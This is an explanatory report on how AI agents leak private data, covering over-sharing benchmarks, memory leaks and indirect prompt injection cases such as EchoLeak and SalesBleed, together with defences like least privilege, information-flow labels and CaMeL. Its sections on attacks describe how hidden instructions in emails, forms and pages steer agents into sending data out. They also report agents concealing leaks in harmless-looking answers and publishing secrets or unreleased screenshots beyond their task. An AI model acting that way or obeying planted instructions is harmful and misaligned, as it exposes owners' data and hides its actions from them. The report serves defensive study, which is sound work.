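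Bans still have some use. A filter for social security numbers would probably have caught the one in Jarvis's answer, though not the medical details.

Agents seem to protect data roughly as if they were following a list of sensitive types. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that agents leaked credit card details in 17.1% of cases on average and social security numbers in 29.4%, but booking details in 76.5% and personal preferences in 84.7%. This is probably because models have learned to recognise a card number as sensitive wherever it appears, whereas the sensitivity of a hotel booking depends on who sees it.

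### How often agents over-share

Researchers have built several benchmarks, or standard tests, for this kind of mistake, with no attacker involved. The tests give an agent an ordinary task and applications full of invented data, then check whether its message contains anything the recipient should not see. AgentDAM, an early example from 2025, tested whether web agents used private data that their task did not need.

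Goel and Gurevych tested 15 agents on 117 scenarios in a workspace with six applications, including a calendar, a messenger and a shopping list. In one scenario the owner wants to send a colleague the list of office supplies, and the agent includes personal items from the same list. Other scenarios use a vague request, such as summarising a to-do list, or material that suits one recipient but not another. On average, the agents leaked something in 67.9% of scenarios. These are the results for six of the models:

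| Model | Included everything needed | Leaked something private | Refused or deflected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 13.7% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1% | 46.2% | 15.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 52.1% | 60.7% | 6.8% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 64.1% | 82.9% | 2.6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 78.6% | 91.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% | 98.3% | 0.0% |

Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 were about equally good at including what the task required, but one leaked in about a seventh of the scenarios and the other in nine-tenths, so leaking is not simply a consequence of being useful. The rates overstate leakage in everyday use, because the program that generated the scenarios favoured those in which trial agents completed the task and leaked. Goel and Gurevych advise using the rates to rank agents. The scoring looks sound, since two people who checked a tenth of the benchmark without seeing the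 scores reached judgements that closely matched the scores.

Guo and colleagues tested newer models on 936 tasks in 11 kinds of application. In one task, a recruiter asks for an update on a candidate, and an agent running GPT-6 Astra sends the hiring manager details of a background check that the update did not need. To decide what counted as private, the team had a language model judge each item from the viewpoints of people who are strict, moderate and relaxed about privacy. They kept an item only if all three judgements were that sharing it would be wrong. This excludes many borderline cases, but all three judgements come from the same model. The team also used a model to check the judgements against written privacy policies.

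The share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent software. The same model's rate could differ by more than 10 percentage points depending on the software around it. When the team ran each task five times, the leakage rate rose by 4 to 19 points, so a single trial understates the risk of a task that an agent repeats every week. As in the other benchmark, the tasks encouraged mistakes. None asked for private data, but some asked for a briefing that a reader could understand on its own, which gives an agent a reason to add background.

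*CI-Work* (2026), a benchmark for office work, gave agents 125 situations, each with four sensitive items and four that the task required. Violation rates ranged from 15.8% for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9% for Grok-3. These older models did better than most of the newer ones in the other two tests, which suggests that the rates depend heavily on task design. Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026) reports that Cyberhaven, a data security company, tested five models on 100 simulated business tasks, and the agents disclosed confidential information in 87 of them. The same caution applies to this result. The agents had permission to publish outside the company, so a mistake in a draft could become public at once.

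### Leaks through memory

An agent's memory can carry private data from one setting into another long after a task has ended. OpenClaw adds the owner's profile and the agent's instructions to the context at every turn, and it keeps a long-term memory file and daily logs that the agent can search. If several people share the agent, one person's details may be in the context when another asks a question. Notes about a document also do not automatically inherit its access rights, so an agent may repeat information from a document it can no longer open.

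The day after the incident with the made-up password, Ash's owner asked it to post a summary of the previous day. Ash published a long account on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and again revealed the existence of the secret, which the researcher had shared in a different conversation. Agents may also leave one person's details in a template meant for later cases, so Guo and colleagues included tasks that ask for reusable reference material.

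Data can also leak between users through a fault in the software that an agent connects to, which a more careful model would not prevent. Oso's *AI Agents Gone Rogue* lists a bug in the server that connects AI agents to Asana, a project management service. The bug let users at one organisation reach other organisations' projects and tasks. Asana took the server offline, fixed the bug and notified its customers, and there was no confirmed misuse.

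Less evidence exists about how often memory causes leaks than about over-sharing within a single task. Goel and Gurevych mention one benchmark for persistent memory, CIMemories, but it tests models rather than agents working across several live applications.

Memory can also spread unsafe behavior. At one software vendor in the PixelLeak investigation, agents began posting screenshots publicly in early July. Within a week, more than a dozen had saved the method as a "skill", a written procedure to follow on every development task. They then published more than a thousand screenshots and recordings, with descriptions of features still weeks or months from release.

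## How do hidden instructions make an agent send data to outsiders?

An outsider can get private data out of an agent by hiding instructions in an email, a web page or a form that the agent reads. If the model follows them, the agent may look up its owner's files and send them to the attacker. Researchers call this "indirect" prompt injection because the attacker reaches the model through other material, without talking to it. It differs from jailbreaking, in which the user tries to make a model break its rules.

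### Commands and data in one stream

The developer's instructions, the owner's request and a stranger's email all reach the model as a single sequence of tokens. Developers usually mark where each part begins, but the marks are tokens too. Developers can also train a model to give the owner's words more weight than an email's. This makes the model less likely to follow instructions in the email, but doesn't rule it out.

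A model also can't ignore every instruction in the text it reads. In the television errand, the shop may tell customers on its price-match page to send their order number, and the email assistant has to send it to get the refund. The model must therefore judge which strangers' instructions serve its owner's purpose, and an attacker tries to make his instruction look like one that does.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

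The software developer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, naming it after an older attack called SQL injection. SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. A carelessly built website pastes whatever a visitor types into an SQL command, so a visitor who types SQL instead of a name can get the database to run it. Attackers have used this for nearly 30 years to copy or alter whole databases.

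Parameterised queries prevent this. The developer writes the command in advance with a blank for the customer's name, and the website sends the visitor's entry separately. The database searches for whatever arrives in the blank as a name and never runs it as a command. This works for every possible entry, so the developer doesn't have to guess what an attacker might type.

Unlike a parameterised SQL query, a language model has no separate slot for data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that this makes comparing the two attacks dangerous. He worries that developers who remember how SQL injection was solved will expect a similar fix. Inside a model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". Marking the data, training the model to rank its instructions and scanning for attacks all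 add a distinction between instructions and data that the model itself does not enforce.

David C prefers to call the model a confusable deputy. In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its special powers for someone who has fewer. Programmers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks language models are "inherently confusable", so developers should assume that some attacks will work and limit the damage. His argument is about current models and does not rule out a future design that keeps commands and data apart. But The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that OpenAI has also conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

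### Three conditions for data theft

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

- the agent has access to private data;
- it reads untrusted content, meaning any text or image an attacker could control;
- it can communicate with the outside in a way that could carry the data.

The email assistant meets all three conditions through the inbox alone: the inbox holds years of private messages, anyone can write to it, and the assistant can send mail from it. Removing any one condition prevents the theft, but the owner loses a useful function each time.

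The owner could cut off the assistant's access to private data by giving it a new mailbox that contains only the television receipt. A hostile email could still make the assistant write to a stranger, but the assistant would have little to reveal beyond the receipt. It could still finish this errand, but it could no longer search old messages or answer questions about them.

If the owner instead blocks untrusted content, the assistant can read only what the owner has written. It can't open the shop's policy page or the shop's reply, so the errand fails. The owner could compromise by allowing only trusted sources, but an attacker may have taken over a trusted sender's account, and a respectable shop's page may include reviews by strangers.

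The owner could also stop the assistant from sending data out. It would still read everything and draft the email, and the owner would send it. But blocking outgoing mail is not enough, because a web search or page visit also sends information to someone else's computer. Willison considers the possible ways to send data out almost limitless. An assistant with none of them could work only on material that other software had fetched for it.

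These conditions only concern data theft. An assistant that can't send anything out might still obey an instruction to delete messages or to leave one out of a summary. The conditions apply to all of an assistant's tools combined. Willison warned that people were connecting tools from different makers, each reasonable by itself, and meeting all three conditions without noticing. In one case, a single GitHub tool met all three because it could read public comments that anyone might have written, open private projects and publish text.

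### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files, chats and shared documents. In January 2025, security researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft about a weakness they called EchoLeak, which let an outsider steal this material by emailing an employee. The employee did not have to click on anything. When they later asked Copilot a question, its search for background could bring the outsider's email into the context along with internal documents, and the model could then follow the instructions in the email.

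Copilot's access rights did not prevent this, because the employee was entitled to see everything Copilot had opened. Those rights limited which documents Copilot could read for him, but not which sources it could take instructions from. Aim's researchers, quoted in TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, objected that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, recognised his three conditions in the attack and counted about a dozen products with similar weaknesses.

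The flaw received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft said in its disclosure that nobody had exploited the flaw in a real attack, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Microsoft is in the best position to know because it runs the service, but it also has an interest in reporting that no attacks occurred.

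### SalesBleed

Salesforce sells software in which companies keep records of their customers, and its Agentforce agents work with those records. On 24 September 2026, Zenity Labs, a group of security researchers, disclosed weaknesses in Agentforce that it called SalesBleed. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) explains that many companies have a public web form for prospective customers, and whatever a visitor enters goes straight into the customer records. An attacker could enter instructions in the form, and an agent that later read the record as part of its normal work could follow them. The attacker needed no password, and no employee had to click on anything.

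Zenity's test extracted company names and deal sizes. The researchers noted that the same method could have reached anything the agent could look up, which in a typical installation includes accounts and contacts. *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026) reports that the agent could also have posted phishing messages in a company's internal Slack chat. Employees would probably trust such a message more than one from a stranger.

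Salesforce's existing safeguard against this kind of data leak had a gap. Zenity reported the problem in June, and Salesforce closed the gap on 18 August. Poireault mentions no attack by criminals, but that is weaker reassurance than Microsoft's explicit statement about EchoLeak.

The repair blocked one route for sending data out but did not change how the model reads a record. Willison observed in 2025 that companies usually respond this way. An attacker who finds another route can then reuse the same kind of instruction. Agentforce had had a similar problem a few months earlier. In April 2026 another company, Capsule Security, disclosed that outsiders could steal data through public forms from both Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio, and the makers of both products issued patches. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks*, an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents,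 classes this as exploitation "in practice", but its summary describes a discovery by researchers, not a theft by criminals.

### What criminals are known to have done

Researchers have shown that this kind of attack is possible. There is separate evidence that criminals are trying it, but much less evidence that they are succeeding.

Google searched several editions of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for hidden instructions aimed at AI. Malicious ones increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. The security company Forcepoint also searched for such pages and found the same templates on several websites, which suggested to its researchers that the people behind them were sharing tools. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*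 also reports hidden instructions on real web pages. These searches don't measure how often the attacks succeed, because an agent may never visit the page or may ignore the instructions there.

In July 2026 the email security company Proofpoint reported that sellers on closed criminal forums were developing and advertising tools for indirect prompt injection (Tarre, 2026, *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*). Subscriptions started at about $150 a month (Underhill, 2026, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*). The advertisements show that sellers expect customers, but the tools may not work, since criminals also sell each other products that don't. Proofpoint also has a commercial interest in reporting such threats because it sells protection against them.

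Criminals are preparing and planting hidden instructions to steal data, but there is little public evidence of how much they have stolen. OWASP's incident record also contains few prompt injection cases, though victims may not notice a theft.

### Leaks that the answer does not show

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested how much an agent's owner would notice. The researchers built an agent on Qwen 2.5, a small open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, and placed a secret in its context. The user asked the agent to summarise a web page containing hidden instructions to send the secret away. The researchers recorded every request that reached a computer standing in for the attacker's, rather than judging the agent by its answer.

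The agent leaked data in 423 of 480 runs (88%). In 95% of the successful attacks, its final answer was harmless, so a user who read only that answer would have had no reason to suspect a leak. In 120 further runs with ordinary pages, the agent never contacted the attacker's computer, so the hidden instructions were the cause.

The 88% figure is weak evidence about current commercial agents. Lan and colleagues deliberately favoured the attacker by putting the secret in plain view and giving the model almost no standing instructions, and they tested only one small, older model. They argue that stronger models might do worse because they follow instructions more faithfully. Newer tests suggest this is not true in general, since some of the most capable models are also the hardest to attack. The finding about visibility is more likely to apply to current agents, because an agent's answer and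 its tool calls are separate outputs, and nothing forces the answer to mention every call.

Concealment was less reliable in a larger study. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan with AI companies and the British and American government AI institutes. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and kept it out of its final answer. In one, the attack had to make an agent checking for urgent email mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. When Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action, its answer also met the scenario's conditions about half the time, compared with about a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5. An attentive owner would therefore catch some attacks, though perhaps only after the data had been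 sent.

### How often attacks succeed

Success rates from different tests are hard to compare because some tests report the share of attempts that succeed, while others report the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. If an attacker fails 99 times in one scenario and then succeeds, the success rate is 1% by attempts and 100% by scenarios.

The competition's 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from late 2025. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit for attacks of this kind, because participants could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause. But the figures leave out harmful actions that the agent failed to hide. Including those, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts.

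Participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%), even though only 0.5% of their attempts succeeded. They made about 12,000 attempts, an average of roughly 320 per scenario.

By the autumn of 2026, attacks written by people in the competition worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models, according to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). The Google DeepMind team therefore built an AI attacker. Sixteen agents worked in pairs on each scenario, saw how the target responded, shared notes and copied each other's best attempts. They had at most 320 tries between them.

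The team used 100 invented scenarios with harmless goals. In one, the owner asks for a tutoring session, and the attacker tries to make the agent record a blood pressure reading. Kurakin and colleagues chose such goals because a model might otherwise refuse only because it recognises the action as dangerous, even though it had accepted the stranger's instruction. These are the shares of scenarios in which the strongest attacker, running on Gemini 4 Argon, succeeded:

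| Target model | Within 150 tries | Within 320 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (open-weight) | 99% | 99% |

The result depended heavily on the attacker. Within 150 tries, the strongest attacker broke Gemini 4 Argon in 13% of scenarios, while attackers running on weaker models broke it in at most about 3%. A model can therefore become less resistant when better attackers appear, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

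The table probably overstates the risk of theft, because Google had switched off the protections that normally surround its models, and because an agent that would record a stranger's blood pressure might still refuse to send him a password. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), which tested instructions injected into documents, offers some support for the second reason. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 10.7% of the time on average, but only 2% when the goal was to extract data. Attacks on three small open-weight models succeeded between 84% and 90% of the time on average across all goals. In a smaller experiment by Kurakin and colleagues with Google's protections on, a different AI attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 tries. The scenarios also differed, so the protections may explain only part of the improvement.

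Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5 are the most favourable. No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a Gray Swan test, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. However, the company was testing its own model, and 15 attempts is far fewer than 320. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of the attacks an agent will meet, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%.

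Older models are much more vulnerable than these figures suggest. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that pools old and new models, ran more than 21,000 attacks without added defences. The agent was compromised in 19.6% of them according to a judging model, and in 15.4% according to a simpler automatic check.

A criminal may be able to subscribe to the same product as his victim and practise on his own copy, since he usually can't make hundreds of attempts on one person's inbox and see how the assistant responds to each. He can then reuse any attack that works. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally worked on, at least half succeeded again. The few that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 also worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model in the competition.

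## Which controls keep an agent from leaking data?

Some controls make a leak less likely by improving the model's judgement. Developers can train the model to resist hidden instructions, run a detector over incoming text or put a warning in the standing instructions. Other controls take the decision away from the model. If the email assistant cannot open the owner's medical letters, no hidden instruction can make it send them. This guarantee assumes, for instance, that the software blocking access has no faults and that the assistant has no other route to the letters. It also doesn't cover what the model memorised in training, for which differential privacy offers a comparable guarantee.

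### Training, detectors and warnings

OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an AI attacker it built for this purpose. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) explains that GPT-Red sends an attack, reads the response and uses it to improve the next attempt. The article reports that this training cut GPT-5.6's failures on the hardest benchmark to a sixth, and that the model failed against only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. The 0.05% rate comes from the attacker the model trained against, and a different attacker may find other weaknesses. OpenAI still relies on people to test attacks that use images or unfold over several turns.

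Companies also fix weaknesses after release. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company automatically searches for attacks on its browser agent so it can patch them before criminals use them. This protects users only from the attacks OpenAI finds first and from very similar ones.

A detector scans incoming text for injected instructions, but the same words can be harmless or hostile. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to delete a file, which may be routine cleanup if the owner wrote it and sabotage if a stranger did. A detector that checks only the wording has to block both or allow both. To do better, it has to establish who wrote the text, what the owner wants and whether the action serves that purpose. Siu and colleagues define these requirements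 precisely but accept that nobody may be able to build software that meets them perfectly.

Warnings in the prompt are the easiest control to add and probably the weakest, because the model has to interpret the warning as well as the attack. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) argues that attackers manipulate this interpretation. Its system, FLOWSEAL, keeps some privacy guidance in the agent's context but enforces the rules in code that the agent cannot influence. A separate checker returns only "safe" or "blocked", since an explanation could reveal something about a protected record.

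### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, writes that "in application security 99% is a failing grade", because an attacker can keep looking for the remaining 1%. If each independent attempt succeeds 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success is about 63% after 100 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) and about 95% after 300. At a success rate of 0.05%, the chance is only about 5% after 100 attempts, but more than 99% after 10,000.

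This calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier attempts. That assumption failed in Gray Swan's competition, described in the previous section. If it had held, participants would have broken Claude Opus 4.5 in about 80% of the scenarios, given the overall success rate, but they did so in only 35%. Their successes clustered in the scenarios where the model was weak, and many attempts elsewhere probably had almost no chance.

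Projecting from early attempts can also underestimate an attacker's success. Google DeepMind's AI attacker broke 34% of the scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon after 320 tries. It would have broken about 26% if its success rate from the first 150 tries had stayed constant. The attacker most likely did better because its agents learned from their failures and shared what worked.

The same caution applies to stacked defences. Two detectors that each miss 1% of attacks would together miss one in 10,000 if their mistakes were unrelated. But if developers trained both on similar examples, an attack that fools one will often fool the other, and the pair will miss far more than one in 10,000.

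### Limiting what the agent can reach

Least privilege limits the damage when a model makes a mistake. For the television errand, the owner's software could let the assistant read only the shop's messages and write only to the shop. Natanzi and Tang also recommend tools with narrow, structured functions, so that a tool for requesting refunds can't send an arbitrary email. The same principle should apply to add-ons such as skills, because a skill that runs with all of an agent's permissions puts everything the agent can reach at risk. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) cites a Cisco finding that 26% of about 31,000 public agent skills contained at least one vulnerability.

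Someone must decide in advance what access a task needs, which is hard when the agent chooses its own steps. Short-lived access helps with this. The software can issue a credential for one task that expires an hour later, so a stranger who finds it in a public file the following week can't use it. But this doesn't stop an agent from sending data out during that hour.

Redaction keeps particular details from the model. Before the model reads a receipt, for example, ordinary software replaces the card number with a placeholder. If a later tool call needs the number, the software puts it back just before making the call. The model can't reveal a number it never received, but the software must first recognise what is private, as it must when cleaning training data.

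Session isolation gives each task, or each person who talks to the agent, a separate context and memory. A secret from one conversation then can't appear in a summary of another, as happened with the agent Ash. But the agent also forgets useful things, such as the owner's preference for refunds over store credit. Strict isolation can also make tasks fail. In *FLOWSH*, Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) built a command line for agents that runs every command in a fresh, isolated environment and ends all its processes when the command finishes. Of 86 failed runs on a benchmark of command-line work, 21 failed because the task needed a program to keep running in the background.

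A list of allowed destinations restricts where data can go, and is usually enforced by a program that all network traffic must pass through. It can't separate safe messages from unsafe ones sent to the same place. Kim and colleagues note that fetching a public web page is normally acceptable unless the requested address contains confidential data, so a fixed list will be either insecure or too restrictive. GitHub would be on most software developers' lists, yet agents published the private screenshots there in the PixelLeak cases. Read-only web access isn't safe either. Kim and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI agents with such access wrote to a public wiki.

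In tests, an agent limited to common websites and barred from changing critical settings completed 76.5% of office task runs, compared with 94.1% for an unrestricted agent. Most of the drop came from tasks that needed blocked sites. An agent under stricter limits completed 47.1% of the office runs and only 2.2% of the command-line runs.

Logs let the owner discover a leak, change the exposed passwords and warn the people affected, but they don't prevent it. A useful log records each request as the software sends it, because the agent's own report may leave out the theft, as it usually did in the *Silent Egress* experiment. A log that stores the full text of messages can become another store of private data, so it is safer to record only where each message went and which files the agent had read.

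### Human approval and its fatigue

Human approval is a strong control if the owner understands each request and has time to consider it. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. The decline in attention is more worrying than the approval rate, because an attack may arrive after dozens of harmless requests. The high rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are legitimate.

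The requests can also be hard to judge. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) shows a single Claude Code command that changes folder, edits a settings file, runs a test program and saves its output. An owner who wants to allow changes in one folder has to work out whether that command does anything else. Willison adds that fatigue affects careful people too, citing the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing message while tired from jet lag.

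One remedy is for the agent to ask its owner to approve the data it uses instead of each action. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that contains ten tasks. The owner can approve ten separate actions, or read the email once and endorse it as trustworthy, after which the agent carries out all ten. The paper's agent, Prudentia, chooses between these options and reduced the number of human decisions by up to a factor of 1.9 compared with an earlier system. But an endorsement covers everything in the email, so if the owner overlooks a hidden instruction, the agent will trust that too.

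### Labels on the email assistant's data

Ordinary access control determines whether an agent may open a file but doesn't track what happens to the contents afterwards. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends adding information-flow control, which labels data and keeps the labels attached as the data moves. Software checks the labels before each tool call, so protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

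Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use labels with two parts. One part records whether the data comes from a trusted source, and the other lists who may read it. When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece is untrusted, and only people allowed to read both may read the result. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D another, then

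{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

and only B and C may read a summary of the two. These labels would suit the email assistant:

| Data | Trusted? | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's request | Yes | Anyone |
| The shop's receipt | No | Owner, shop |
| A letter from the owner's doctor | No | Owner, doctor |
| The shop's price-match page | No | Anyone |

Kolluri and colleagues apply two rules. The assistant may take an action with consequences, such as deleting a message, only if everything that influenced the action is trusted. It may send a message if every recipient is a permitted reader, or if only trusted data influenced the decision to send it. Once the assistant has read the request, the receipt and the price-match page, its context is untrusted, and only the owner and the shop may read anything it writes.

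| Proposed tool call | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Email the order number to the shop | Allowed | The shop may read the receipt |
| Email the receipt to a stranger's address | Blocked | The stranger is not a permitted reader |
| Search the web for the order number | Blocked | The search company is not a permitted reader |
| Delete the receipt | Blocked | Untrusted text may have influenced the decision |
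| Open the doctor's letter, then email the shop | Email blocked | Only the owner may read both the receipt and the letter |

The software can refer a blocked call to the owner instead of refusing it. The method is cautious enough to block the email in the last row even if its text contains nothing medical, because the software can't detect which parts of the context the model used.

FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues, reduces this problem by hiding untrusted data from the main model. It stores the receipt under a name, such as "email 1", which the main model can pass to a tool without reading the contents. If the main model needs a fact from the receipt, a second model without tools reads the text and answers in a fixed format. The rules may accept a yes-or-no answer, even one drawn from an untrusted email, because it carries so little information. With its rules on, FIDES stopped every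 attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted instructions. Some attacks succeeded with the rules off, so hiding the data was not enough by itself.

The guarantee covers only data that the agent passes on directly. An observer might still learn something from which tools the agent uses and in what order. Costa and colleagues judged that preventing this too would block almost every outside call after the agent had read anything private. The system also depends on the owner's messages really coming from the owner, which requires proof of identity.

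Labels don't show whether a disclosure is appropriate. The shop is allowed to read the whole receipt, so the rules let the assistant repeat the owner's home address to the shop even when there is no reason to. Trusted data alone can also justify sending a message anywhere, so the second rule does little to prevent an agent's own mistakes when no attacker is involved. Kim and colleagues note that a developer can remove that exception, but the agent would then request approval more often.

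### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, goes further and fixes the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. It builds on a design with two models that Willison proposed in 2023. On the television errand it might work like this:

1. A privileged model sees the owner's request and the list of tools, but no emails or web pages. It writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted version of the Python language.
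2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the receipt without showing it to the privileged model.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the receipt and returns the order number.
4. The interpreter records where the number came from and who may read it.
5. Before sending the refund request, the interpreter checks the recipient's address. If the address comes from the owner's contacts, the email goes out. If it comes from an untrusted message, the interpreter asks the owner.

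A hidden instruction in the receipt can't add a step to the plan, because the model that writes the plan never reads the receipt. But in Willison's original design, the instruction could make the quarantined model return a false value, such as the attacker's address instead of the shop's. CaMeL's last two steps address this problem.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks, and estimates that using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls. CaMeL can't handle a request such as "do what this email asks", because the planning model isn't allowed to read the email that contains the steps. Its designers didn't consider prompt injection solved. Users still have to write and maintain the policies, and may tire of the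 approval requests.

### The systems that followed

Researchers have since tried to recover some of the lost usefulness and cover cases that CaMeL leaves out. Zhou and colleagues' system, ELBA, lets an agent write new code after reading untrusted data, but checks each program against the rules before and while it runs. With the rules on, ELBA completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL but took about three times as long.

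An agent's memory also needs protection. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that saves an invoice on Monday and pays it on Tuesday. If an attacker put a false account number in the invoice, the danger lasts as long as the saved copy. SPA therefore stores the label with the data and shows the planning model only a description of the data. When the agent uses the invoice on Tuesday, the account number is still labeled untrusted.

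*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks a complete plan before its first step runs. This can enforce rules about order, such as requiring the owner's approval before a refund request goes out. If the check finds a path that breaks a rule, it returns that path to the planning model, which tries to repair the plan. SPA gives the planner no second try, because Girrens and Wang worry that a model could keep adjusting an unsafe plan until it passed.

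Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect because a plan written in advance must allow for every window that might appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found that these plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 in AgentDojo. Their system retained up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker couldn't add steps to the plan but could still use misleading on-screen content to steer the agent into a harmful branch that the plan already contained.

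These are the scores with no person available to approve blocked calls:

| System and test | Attacks that succeeded with rules on | Tasks completed with rules on | Tasks completed without rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, 21 Slack tasks, four newer models | 0 of 105 per model | 19–29% | 62–81% |
| ELBA, same tasks and models | 0 of 105 per model | 38–48% | 67–86% |
| SPA, AgentDojo | 0.0% | 29.0% | 53.0% |
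| SPA, linked requests with memory | 0.2% | 35.3% | 62.5% |
| FLOWSH, 17 office tasks | 0 of 40 | 58.8% | 94.1% |

The CaMeL figures come from a rerun by Zhou and colleagues on one part of AgentDojo, so they don't contradict the original 67%. The tests differ too much to rank all the systems, but the loss of usefulness is large in every row.

The zeros for CaMeL and ELBA prove little, because the same models resisted all 105 attacks without any rules. Zhou and colleagues therefore ran a harsher test on ELBA. Whenever part of the agent received text with a planted instruction, they removed its real task and left only that text, so that it would follow the attacker. Between 16% and 42% of attacks succeeded without rules, depending on the model, but none of the 735 attacks on each model succeeded with them. The benchmark's automatic scoring flagged 29 runs across the whole test, but the researchers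 found no violation when they checked them by hand. Kim and colleagues made an equally harsh assumption for FLOWSH, that an attacker whose text reached the model controlled everything the model wrote. These results are much stronger evidence than resistance to a fixed list of attacks, because they don't depend on the model behaving well.

Without an approver, FLOWSH completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data and all 6 that combined untrusted data with public data, but only 6 of the 27 that involved both untrusted and private data. Willison's three conditions for data theft can all be met when an agent handles untrusted and private data together, as an email assistant does in most of its work.

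With an approver, FLOWSH completed 21 of those 27 runs and 88.2% of all office runs. It requested 1.2 approvals per completed task, compared with 6.7 for an unrestricted agent that requested approval for every call it couldn't guarantee to be safe. In 39 of 45 attacks, the first request to reach the approver was the attack itself. The approver in this test was a program that never made a mistake, so the figures measure interruptions, not human judgement. People probably pay more attention to one request than to seven, but Kim and colleagues haven't tested whether fewer requests lead to better decisions.

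### Better models or tighter limits?

Researchers disagree about whether better-trained models will eventually make such limits unnecessary. The case for training has become stronger. The four models that Zhou and colleagues tested resisted every fixed attack without help, and GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 did very well in their makers' tests. Training also makes models only slightly less useful. And only a model with good judgement can recognise that the shop doesn't need the owner's home address.

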